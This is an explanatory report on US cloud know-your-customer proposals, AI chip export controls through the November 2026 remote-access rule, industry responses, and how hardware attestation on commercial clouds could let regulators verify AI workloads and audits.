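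The proposal defined infrastructure broadly, covering virtual servers, dedicated servers, proxy services and content delivery networks, including free trials. A foreign student trying out a server for an afternoon would have to go through an identity check, as would a company planning to spend $100 million.

The AI reporting requirement was much narrower. If a transaction could result in a foreign person training a covered model, the provider would have to report it within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Commerce would publish the technical threshold later and update it as technology changed. A provider would count as knowing about a training run if it was aware that one was highly probable, so it could not avoid reporting by choosing not to ask.

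The report would name the customer and its owners, and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model's weights and any serious security breaches in the previous four years. Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies would probably have to rely on customers for the more sensitive answers. Customers might not want to give those answers to a provider that also competes with them in AI.

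In one of Commerce's examples, a US company buys a stake in a foreign developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. If the company has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model, it must report the transaction. Hyperscalers would have had to report such training runs even when they had invested in the customer.

Commerce treated American resellers as providers, but allowed them to adopt the identification programme of the company whose services they resold. Foreign resellers would need their own programmes, and the US provider would have to make sure they had them. The provider would have to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request, and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem. Foreign resellers would send their training reports to the US provider, which would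 pass them on to Commerce. A hyperscaler with many resellers would therefore, in effect, have supervised smaller foreign cloud businesses.

Commerce could also take "special measures" to ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole foreign jurisdiction. It would first have to consider, among other things, whether this would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. Companies that broke the rule would risk a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could lead to a criminal fine of up to $1 million or, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

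### The exemption and the cost

A provider could avoid most of the identity requirements by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse. The programme would have to define warning signs of malicious activity, detect them, respond to them and keep up with new threats. The provider's board or a senior manager would have to approve it. Commerce would also consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry consortium for sharing threat information. Even exempt providers would still have to make the AI training reports.

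This was a sensible alternative, since a company that detects attacks well may prevent more harm than one that keeps a copy of every customer's passport. It probably suited large companies best because they already had security teams doing this work. Commerce expected the consortium to give smaller providers tools and expertise, which might have reduced their disadvantage.

Commerce estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was wide largely because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate counted 25 main providers, while the high one added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the US, although Commerce thought that most of them did not resell cloud services. The average annual cost per company counted is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one. Either amount would be negligible for AWS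 but a noticeable expense for a reseller with ten employees.

The estimate covered staff time for jobs such as writing the programme, checking customers and dealing with foreign resellers. It did not include sales that US providers might lose if foreign customers went elsewhere, which was Amazon's main complaint. Commerce also considered exempting small companies but decided that attackers could use them to get in.

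### What the companies told Commerce

Friedman (2024) reports in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* that Commerce received nearly 500 comments, compared with 21 in 2021. Amazon's cloud business argued that the rule would undermine its own purpose by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024). The company also said that other customers might move to less secure computers on their own premises, and that the rule would divert resources from more effective work against attackers.

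Amazon's prediction is plausible for ordinary customers, who can rent a small server in dozens of countries. It is less convincing for frontier developers. Few foreign companies could offer them tens of thousands of advanced chips, and American companies still held four of the top five places in the cloud market in 2026. But foreign governments could help their own providers catch up. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American scheme could "reinforce American dominance" and expose trade secrets. They thought the rule might encourage Europeans who already wanted to restrict US cloud companies.

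Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposal, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The request is largely consistent with Microsoft's 2023 plan, KY3C, which concerned designated AI models and sensitive uses. Commerce wanted information on anyone abroad who rented a server, and Microsoft could support its own plan while still considering that broader requirement a waste of money.

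BSA, a software trade group, made a similar distinction. It said KYC requirements could play "an important role" in AI policy if they focused on the most capable models, and asked Commerce to handle the two executive orders separately. SIIA (2024), another trade group, announced a joint industry letter that also called for separating the AI reports. The letter favoured the abuse-deterrence programme over identity checks, and warned that the checks could erode foreign customers' trust in US providers. NetChoice (2024), whose members include Amazon and Google, called the identity requirements "hugely burdensome" and thought many customers might take their business abroad. However, a trade group's filing is only weak evidence of what any one member wants.

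The i2Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized internet infrastructure firms, also had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses, users' privacy and national security.

Civil-liberties groups objected for different reasons. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) broadly supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off US infrastructure. But CDT (2024) argued that the reports to Commerce would force some providers to break the Stored Communications Act, which limits when they may give customers' records to the government. If CDT is right, this is a serious problem even for a rule with a very high threshold, because a department cannot override an act of Congress with a regulation. Letting providers keep the records until the government obtained the proper legal order would avoid the conflict, but the government would lose its early warning.

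The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on free expression and privacy, objected that the rule would create large collections of personal data. The Consumer Choice Center (2024) worried about people who rent servers to store private documents and photos or to run cryptocurrency software. Both concerns apply mainly to the broad identity programme. Nearly all the customers in Egan and Heim's scheme would be large companies, and Heim and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's protect individuals' data much more strictly than companies'. The scheme would still collect directors' names and owners' home addresses.

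These filings are good evidence against the claim that hyperscalers simply want KYC. When they were given a concrete proposal, Amazon argued against it and Microsoft tried to narrow it. They seem to have cared most about their ordinary foreign business, which had far more customers than frontier AI and was easier to lose. Microsoft's position, like BSA's, leaves room for checks on a few very large AI customers, where the paperwork would be trivial compared with the contract.

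The filings are weaker evidence on whether know-your-customer rules would help the largest cloud providers against smaller American rivals, because a company can sincerely oppose a cost that it would bear more easily than its competitors. But using regulation to burden rivals works best when customers have nowhere else to go, and Amazon expected some customers to leave for foreign providers.

### Where the rule stands

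Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024 and doubted that complaints from industry or allies would stop it. Commerce does not appear to have issued one. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. FR Tracker, an automated index, also shows no matching final rule in its entry *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

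President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The basic identity programme rests on Trump's own 2021 order, so Commerce could more easily finish that part. Cloud companies disliked this part most, and the government would learn little from it about who was training frontier models. Meanwhile, know-your-customer conditions have also appeared in chip export rules.

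## Chip export rules that favour approved cloud operators

American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, so the US government has a lot of influence over who gets them abroad. It usually controls exports through licences, each covering particular goods for a particular buyer. A data centre that buys chips every few months may need many licences and wait a long time for each. Pre-approval is quicker because the government examines the buyer once, and later shipments go through with little further review. Since 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried several pre-approval rules. The early ones favoured operators that could pass a demanding security review, while the latest mostly favours operators with American headquarters.

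### Clearing a data centre in advance

A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer that the US government has cleared in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The programme began in 2007 for companies in China and later expanded to India. In October 2024, BIS extended it to data centres in other countries where advanced chips required a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. According to *Export License Exception Expanded*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, American exporters could supply a data centre under one general authorisation once it had met stringent requirements.

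An applicant had to disclose its owners, the chips it wanted and their intended use, and its current and expected customers. It also had to describe its physical security, its defences against hackers and its other suppliers, and agree to inspections by US officials. A committee from several government departments would then decide.

The customer list is probably the most sensitive item. A foreign operator would tell the US government who rented its computers, and those customers might include banks, hospitals or its own government. In return, it could plan a large site without wondering whether BIS would approve the next shipment. This would greatly help an operator that expects to buy 100,000 chips, but one that wants 1,000 would have to do much of the same paperwork for a small fraction of the benefit.

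### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the country and the buyer. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the rule's three tiers of countries to flying first class, flying coach and having no ticket. The US and 18 close allies and partners were in the top tier, which would have had almost unrestricted access. China and other countries under arms embargoes were in the bottom tier. The middle tier held everyone else, including Poland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

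BIS wrote the limits for the middle tier in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed adjusted for number precision:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For the H100 at 16-bit precision, this is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. The main routes for getting chips into a middle-tier country were:

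| Route | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National VEU | 5.06 billion TPP per company in each country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
| Universal VEU | A share of the company's own computing power | Depends on the company |

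A company with national VEU status would need a separate approval for each country it built in. Universal status would let a company build throughout the middle tier with a single approval, but only companies headquartered in top-tier countries could apply. They would have to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies would also have to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US.

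These percentages suited large companies. A hyperscaler with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, enough for a very large training cluster. A smaller GPU cloud with 30,000 could put only 2,100 there, which might not justify building a site. It could instead apply for national status, which had limits far above its likely needs, but it would have to apply separately for each country.

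Approved companies would have to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data. The hyperscalers already met it for parts of their business because they sold to the government, but most GPU clouds did not meet it. Approved companies would also have to protect the weights of advanced models and report regularly to BIS.

According to CSIS, the government wanted some control over location because hyperscalers and GPU clouds choose sites for cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives, and the places that offer these may be hard to protect from Chinese influence. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres, estimated that companies were building about 3 gigawatts of capacity in Malaysia over a few years. That was as much as Meta had used to serve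 its customers worldwide at the start of 2024. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could rent chips outside China without restriction.

### Opposition from companies that could have qualified

Oracle objected most strongly. Its executive vice president Ken Glueck wrote in January 2025 that the rule would be among the most destructive ever for the American technology industry and would give China most of the world market. Oracle would have been eligible to apply for universal status, but the 7 percent cap was a greater obstacle for it than for Microsoft because it was smaller than the three hyperscalers and had recently announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

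Microsoft was more measured. When the rule came out, Brad Smith said the company was confident it could comply with the security standards. In February, he urged the Trump administration to keep those standards but remove the quantity limits. He argued that the limits would make customers in middle-tier countries doubt whether American companies could supply them long term and turn to Chinese ones.

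Nvidia, whose sales the rule would limit, also condemned it. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts tightened, including the allowance for small orders, which it thought smugglers could exploit.

SemiAnalysis accused Microsoft of regulatory capture in the title of its article. Microsoft probably would have gained ground on Oracle in places such as Malaysia. But this does not show that Microsoft wanted the whole rule, since it later lobbied against the caps that gave it the advantage. Its preferred version, with strict security and no caps, would have let Oracle build as much as it liked in Malaysia, though it would still have been expensive for a small GPU cloud or a local operator.

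BIS announced in May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It promised a replacement but did not issue one for a year and a half. In the meantime, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the replacement. BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

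### Microsoft, G42 and the United Arab Emirates

Without a general system of pre-approval, companies and governments negotiated individual arrangements. Microsoft already had one in the UAE. In April 2024, it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Smith joined G42's board. American officials had worried about G42's links to China, and G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment.

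Microsoft and G42 backed the deal with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. Despite its name, it was a contract between the two companies. They promised both governments that they would follow rules on security, trade, responsible use of AI and identifying customers. Reuters reported that Microsoft could enforce G42's obligations through arbitration in London, so the US would not have to rely on Emirati courts.

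Microsoft still needed export licences, but the arrangement seems to have helped it get them. Smith wrote in November 2025 that the Biden administration had let Microsoft ship the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 that September. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft used TPP to convert between chips, the two approvals totalled about 409 million TPP, roughly half of what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country under ordinary licences over three years.

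A contract has some advantages over a regulation. Microsoft knows how to secure a data centre and can inspect G42's work far more often than a government department could. It can also ask for things that would be hard to put into law, such as replacing another supplier's equipment. Microsoft also had a strong reason to take the job seriously, because a leak of American technology would have endangered its licences.

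But Microsoft partly owned the company it was supervising, and it would be in the same position with OpenAI under a licensing scheme. Reporting a minor breach might delay the next shipment of chips. The companies also did not publish the agreement when they announced the deal, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict it is.

Microsoft's position in the UAE was valuable but not exclusive. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. It gave a Saudi company, Humain, the same allowance. A government that at first trusts a foreign operator only when it works with an American partner may later let it buy chips directly.

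### Putting American buyers first

While BIS worked on its replacement, some senators tried to give American buyers priority by law. The GAIN AI Act of 2025, sponsored by Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. Export licence applicants would have had to certify that they had given American buyers the chance to buy the chips and that the export would not delay those buyers' orders.

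A later version added an exemption for "trusted" US persons. An American company that met security and ownership conditions could send chips to its own data centres in much of the world without a licence. For a hyperscaler, this was similar to universal VEU status.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff it did too. Anthropic was also in favour. All three bought or rented large numbers of chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers when chips were scarce. Microsoft and Amazon could also have used the exemption. Their support is therefore better evidence than their statements about the Diffusion Rule that hyperscalers can benefit from export controls.

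Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist and would restrict competition around the world. It denied that sales abroad deprived American customers of chips. Nvidia had an interest in opposing a limit on its sales, but its complaint about competition deserves some weight. When the law gives some customers first refusal, the seller is less free to support new ones, including foreign cloud companies that might compete with the hyperscalers.

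The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill that December. A year later, it does not seem to have been close to passing. *No Red Flags*, SemiAnalysis's December 2026 report on export policy (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), names two other bills as on the way.

However, BIS adopted much of the idea by regulation. Before its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licence applications to send certain advanced chips to China and Macau. Under the new rule, it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This covered AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP. It excluded the newer B200,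 which has a TPP of about 36,000.

The conditions resemble the GAIN AI Act's. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. Its shipments of a given chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of its shipments of that chip to customers in the US.

The buyer must also use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users with headquarters or parent companies in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. If a Chinese cloud company buys the chips, the US government will depend on that company to say who rents them, and the company has much less to lose by giving false answers than an American one does. BIS says it will routinely check the accuracy of the certifications, but it would need China's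 cooperation to inspect a data centre there.

Testing the chips is more practical. Before they leave the US, an independent laboratory must confirm that they perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the US and no financial interest in any party to the sale. It can choose a sample from each batch instead of testing every chip. The testing should stop an exporter from passing off a faster chip as an H200, though it can't show what happens to the chips after delivery.

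BIS estimated that it would receive 100 more licence applications a year and that the extra paperwork would take 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. That seems too little time for documents that include a security plan and a list of foreign users.

The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Shanghai company might therefore get permission to import H200s for a data centre in China, but its application to put the same chips in Malaysia would probably fail, though it could still rent them there from someone else.

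### Why renting was legal

BIS had said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS considered shipping hardware and transferring software or code to be exports, but a customer who only used a remote machine received neither hardware nor software.

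Chinese companies rented computing power abroad on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new computing power in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand under five- to seven-year contracts. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up about 23 percent of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of that rental demand goes to Southeast Asia.

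Congress has tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the government's export powers to the use of controlled chips over a network. The House passed a version in 2024, but it did not become law. The House later passed a new version with support from both parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*. Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act among future legislation in December 2026, after BIS had acted without it.

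### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its new rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the agency to issue it, to stop companies from getting around restrictions through data centres in third countries. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

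The rule has two main parts. One restricts what data centres can provide to Chinese customers, and the other restricts chip shipments to five countries.

Under the restriction on data centres, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, but China is the one that matters commercially.

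"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A data centre with B200s would reach the threshold with about 333 chips, which fit into five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Garcia Herrero says that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre.

Commerce's new rule counts how much computing power Chinese customers can use at once, unlike the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order on AI, which counts computing used over time. A customer running 758 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The new rule therefore reaches far beyond frontier training runs, and will catch companies that use a few hundred chips to adapt an existing model or run a chatbot. The advantage is that a provider can check the number of chips in a contract before the customer starts work, without estimating how efficiently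 the customer will use them.

A provider cannot easily avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator has four linked sites and rents 250 H100s to Chinese companies at each one. Every site is well below 12,000,000 TPP, but together they provide 15.8 million. Large cloud companies routinely link their sites, so this part of the rule may be harder for them than for an operator with one building. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

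The restriction also applies when the use of a chip changes. A Thai operator might buy 2,000 chips to serve local banks, lose the contract, and offer the capacity to a Chinese developer a year later. It would need a licence for the new use, even if it was not the original buyer. The cloud provider checks its tenants, but the seller's duty depends on what the seller knows, so Nvidia and server makers such as Dell also have to ask the provider who will be renting the machines.

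An exception covers the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. It could be important for ByteDance, which runs one of the best-known systems. But recommendation systems and language models can run on the same hardware, and a customer's contract may not be good evidence of how the customer divides its computing time between them.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. An operator two years into a seven-year contract may therefore have to choose between its main tenant and its supply of chips. BIS also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" claims about whether earlier deployments were legal, so operators that relied on the advisory opinions could face disputes over past business as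 well as future sales.

The restriction does not seem to cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries. Nanos and colleagues noted after the rule took effect that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could give Commerce clearer authority to stop this. For now, a Chinese developer faces tighter limits on chips in Johor than on chips in Virginia, where American authorities could inspect them much more easily. This difference may be defensible as security policy, but it also sends business to American sites.

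### The exclusion for American companies

The other main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Commerce says these countries present a "higher-than-normal" risk that someone will divert the chips. The rule exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US from this requirement, as long as the exporter files reports (monthly, according to Stan) on the shipments.

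Some evidence suggests that restricted chips are being diverted to China. Nanos and colleagues found that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan records where it first ships the goods, while China records where they were made, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. The servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers. The research firm concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. The trade figures alone can't establish this, since they include ordinary servers, but they make it unlikely that the problem is trivial.

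Excluding American companies from the licence requirement makes sense if they are less likely to divert chips. They have more to lose in the US, and the US government can investigate them more easily. But a company's nationality is a crude measure of its security. A Malaysian cloud operator with excellent controls needs a licence, while a careless American start-up can import the same chips without one. The VEU programmes instead asked applicants to show that they could protect their chips.

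The exclusion also favours large companies much less than the Diffusion Rule did, because it has no caps based on a company's total computing power and the seller does the reporting. An American GPU cloud with a few thousand chips can use it almost as easily as Amazon can. Foreign companies are at a disadvantage. If a Malaysian cloud and an American one rent neighbouring rooms in the same building, only the American one can get its next servers without a licence.

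American companies still face some restrictions. The exclusion covers shipments to the five countries and does not allow them to serve Chinese customers above 12,000,000 TPP. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restored earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the UAE, so Microsoft's arrangement there is still valuable.

### The first effects in Asia

Asian operators felt the effects within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Nvidia told Dell and Supermicro to hold deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One executive complained that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. That is a serious problem when the deadline is 90 days, especially for operators without a Washington law firm. Companies have until 19 January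 2027 to send BIS formal comments, so the hyperscalers' positions may not be clear for some time.

Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects, according to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues. They estimate that the affected trade is worth a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026, based on public trade statistics. This figure is best read as trade at risk, not money already lost. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of the delayed business may still go ahead if BIS grants licences, so this figure too is likely to overstate the permanent loss so far.

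Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of working data centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. Much of the capacity has unidentified tenants, and the figure would be 63 percent if they were all Chinese. Bridge and DayOne, the two largest operators with links to China, hold 35 percent of the combined capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. They risk losing their main tenants, particularly ByteDance, and can't use the American exclusion to bring in chips for new tenants.

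Southeast Asian banks are the largest known lenders to these projects, so some of the losses would fall on people with no connection to AI or export controls. American investors are exposed too. US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators, and Garcia Herrero reports that all of them are considering a sale. The exclusion might make their sites more attractive to an American buyer.

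She suggests watching whether American hyperscalers take over the space that Chinese tenants leave. They could get it cheaply if operators are desperate, and they can bring in chips without waiting for a licence. But the operators built much of this capacity for Chinese demand, and hyperscalers may not have enough other nearby customers to fill it.

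## How attestation works on a commercial cloud

A cloud company that knows who its customers are and how many chips they use may still have to guess what the chips are doing. Attestation could replace some of that guesswork with signed evidence from the hardware.

Attestation evidence comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell the use of TEEs, called confidential computing, mainly to customers such as hospitals and banks, which have legal duties to protect data and want evidence that the provider's staff cannot read it. Under an AI rule, a regulator would be checking the customer, rather than the customer checking the provider, and the customer might want to cheat and might even own the machine. A product that is good enough for a hospital may therefore not be good enough for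 a regulator.

### One attestation, step by step

The usual names for the participants come from RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The attester is the machine being checked. The endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the machine's signing key. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party, here the regulator, uses the verdict to make a decision. Someone also has to supply reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce.

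A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. A machine loads many pieces of software as it starts, so the hardware combines their hashes into a running total:

new total = hash(old total, hash(next piece of software))

The final total depends on every piece and the order in which they loaded. If an operator loads an extra program before the approved one, the total will not match the expected value.

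Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for a virtual machine (a rented share of a server that behaves like a separate computer) with Intel's TDX technology. A regulator could use it like this:

1. The virtual machine starts, and the processor measures the software that it loads.
2. The regulator sends a random number, which the machine has to include in its report. This stops the operator from sending an old report again.
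3. The processor produces a report of the measurements, and a separate Intel program on the same server signs it.
4. The verifier traces the signing key back to Intel through a chain of certificates.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values.
6. The regulator reads the verdict and decides whether to accept it. It might reject a genuine machine because the firmware is two years old.

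The evidence can reach the verifier by different routes. In RFC 9334's "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a verdict back and shows it to whoever asks, so a developer could present the same verdict to several governments. In the "background check" model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and sends it to a verifier. This model suits a suspicious regulator better because the regulator, as the relying party, can choose the verifier.

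A match on the virtual machine does not always keep the operator out. Many clouds manage customers' programs with a system called Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine with full privileges. They propose attesting the application as well. A separate service, itself inside a TEE, checks the machine and then the program before it releases the keys that decrypt the data, so an administrator who gets into the machine still doesn't have the keys. The verdict a regulator receives has to specify what was measured, because confirming that the virtual machine is genuine is a much weaker finding than confirming that a specific program is running in it.

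### Adding the AI chip

The attestation report described so far covers only the main processor. Nvidia's H100 and later data centre GPUs can also produce signed reports. According to Schambach and colleagues, the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a report signed with a key derived at start-up. A permanent identity key inside the chip certifies the start-up key. The verifier checks with Nvidia that none of the certificates has been revoked, downloads Nvidia's reference values for the installed driver and firmware versions, and compares them with the report.

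Nvidia makes the chip, vouches for the chip's key and supplies the reference values. A verifier run by someone else still depends on Nvidia for all three.

The regulator also needs to know that the two reports describe the same computer. Otherwise, an operator could pair a genuine report from an approved virtual machine with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. As one safeguard, the approved software inside the virtual machine can check the GPU, agree on a secret key with it, and encrypt everything that passes between them. The verifier has already measured that software, which is a reason to trust the result. The software can also put a hash of the GPU's report into the main processor's report before that report is signed, which links the two.

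Encrypting this traffic takes time. Schambach and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on one Nvidia H200. They report that their system adds negligible overhead compared with another confidential machine. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine and GPU, they put the throughput overhead of confidential computing at about 63 percent for one request at a time and 35 percent for 64 requests at once. The wait for the first word of a reply rose by 11 to 38 percent. These are noticeable slowdowns for a commercial service, although the overhead would probably be smaller for a larger model, which spends more of its time calculating and less moving data.

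### Azure, Nitro and Google Cloud

All three major cloud providers offer attestation, but they divide the roles differently. Amazon's best-known version is Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that run on Amazon's own security hardware.

| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Nitro Enclaves | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the security hardware | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia for the GPU | Amazon | AMD or Intel, and Nvidia for the GPU |
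| Who signs the evidence | The processor and GPU, with keys that their makers certify | Amazon's hypervisor, with a key that Amazon certifies | On newer machines, the processor and GPU, with keys that their makers certify |
| Who runs the usual verifier | Microsoft | The customer, or Amazon's key management service | Google |
| Layer that the customer cannot fully inspect | Chip firmware and Microsoft's software beneath the customer's operating system | Amazon's hypervisor and firmware | Chip firmware and Google's virtual firmware |
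| Can the customer use an outside verifier? | Yes | Yes, but it has to trust Amazon's key | Yes |
| GPUs inside the protected area | Some machines | No | Some machines |

On Azure and Google Cloud, a chip maker that doesn't own the data centre vouches for the hardware. To fake a report, the cloud company would need the chip maker's help or a way to break the chip, which its physical access makes easier. On Nitro, Amazon makes the security hardware, writes the hypervisor, signs the evidence and owns the data centre. The evidence may therefore satisfy a regulator that already trusts Amazon, but it doesn't provide an independent check on Amazon itself.

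The same problem would arise with AI chips that cloud companies design, such as Amazon's Trainium. A regulator checking what those chips were running would have no independent manufacturer to ask. Amazon has extended Nitro attestation from enclaves to ordinary virtual machines, including some with AI chips, but Amazon still signs the attestations.

Outside verifiers already work in practice. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) ran a model on Azure with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, and checked the machines with open-source verification software that they hosted themselves. Customers who replace Microsoft's verifier still depend on Microsoft, because it writes some of the software beneath their operating system, and an outsider needs a reference value to check that software. Microsoft has published the source code of a newer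 version of this layer, so outsiders can look for flaws, but customers still run the copy that Microsoft supplies.

Regulated industries are an obvious market for these products, and smaller companies explicitly link them to compliance. Phala, which runs AI models inside TEEs, advertises a signed receipt for every response on its *Private Inference* product page, with the line "The receipt is the audit trail." But this is compliance with rules on privacy and record keeping. None of the three hyperscalers appears to have proposed that an AI law accept attestation as proof, and Microsoft's 2023 licensing plan relied on more ordinary checks.

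### Proving that an approved test ran

Suppose a regulator wants every new model to pass a test of whether it will help make a biological weapon. The developer doesn't want to give the testers its weights, which are worth billions of dollars, and the testers want to keep their questions secret, partly because the developer could train the model on them. A written statement from the developer would protect both secrets, but the regulator would have to trust the developer to report the score accurately.

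Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to do this on a rented cloud machine. The regulator and the testers first agree on the test. The rest goes as follows:

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. It signs a statement containing the public key and the measurements of the image.
2. The developer and the testers each check this statement. If they are satisfied, the developer encrypts its model with the TEE's key, and the testers encrypt their questions and marking software.
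3. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system.
4. Only an overall score comes out. The TEE signs a statement that contains the score along with hashes of the model and the test, then publishes it in a public log.

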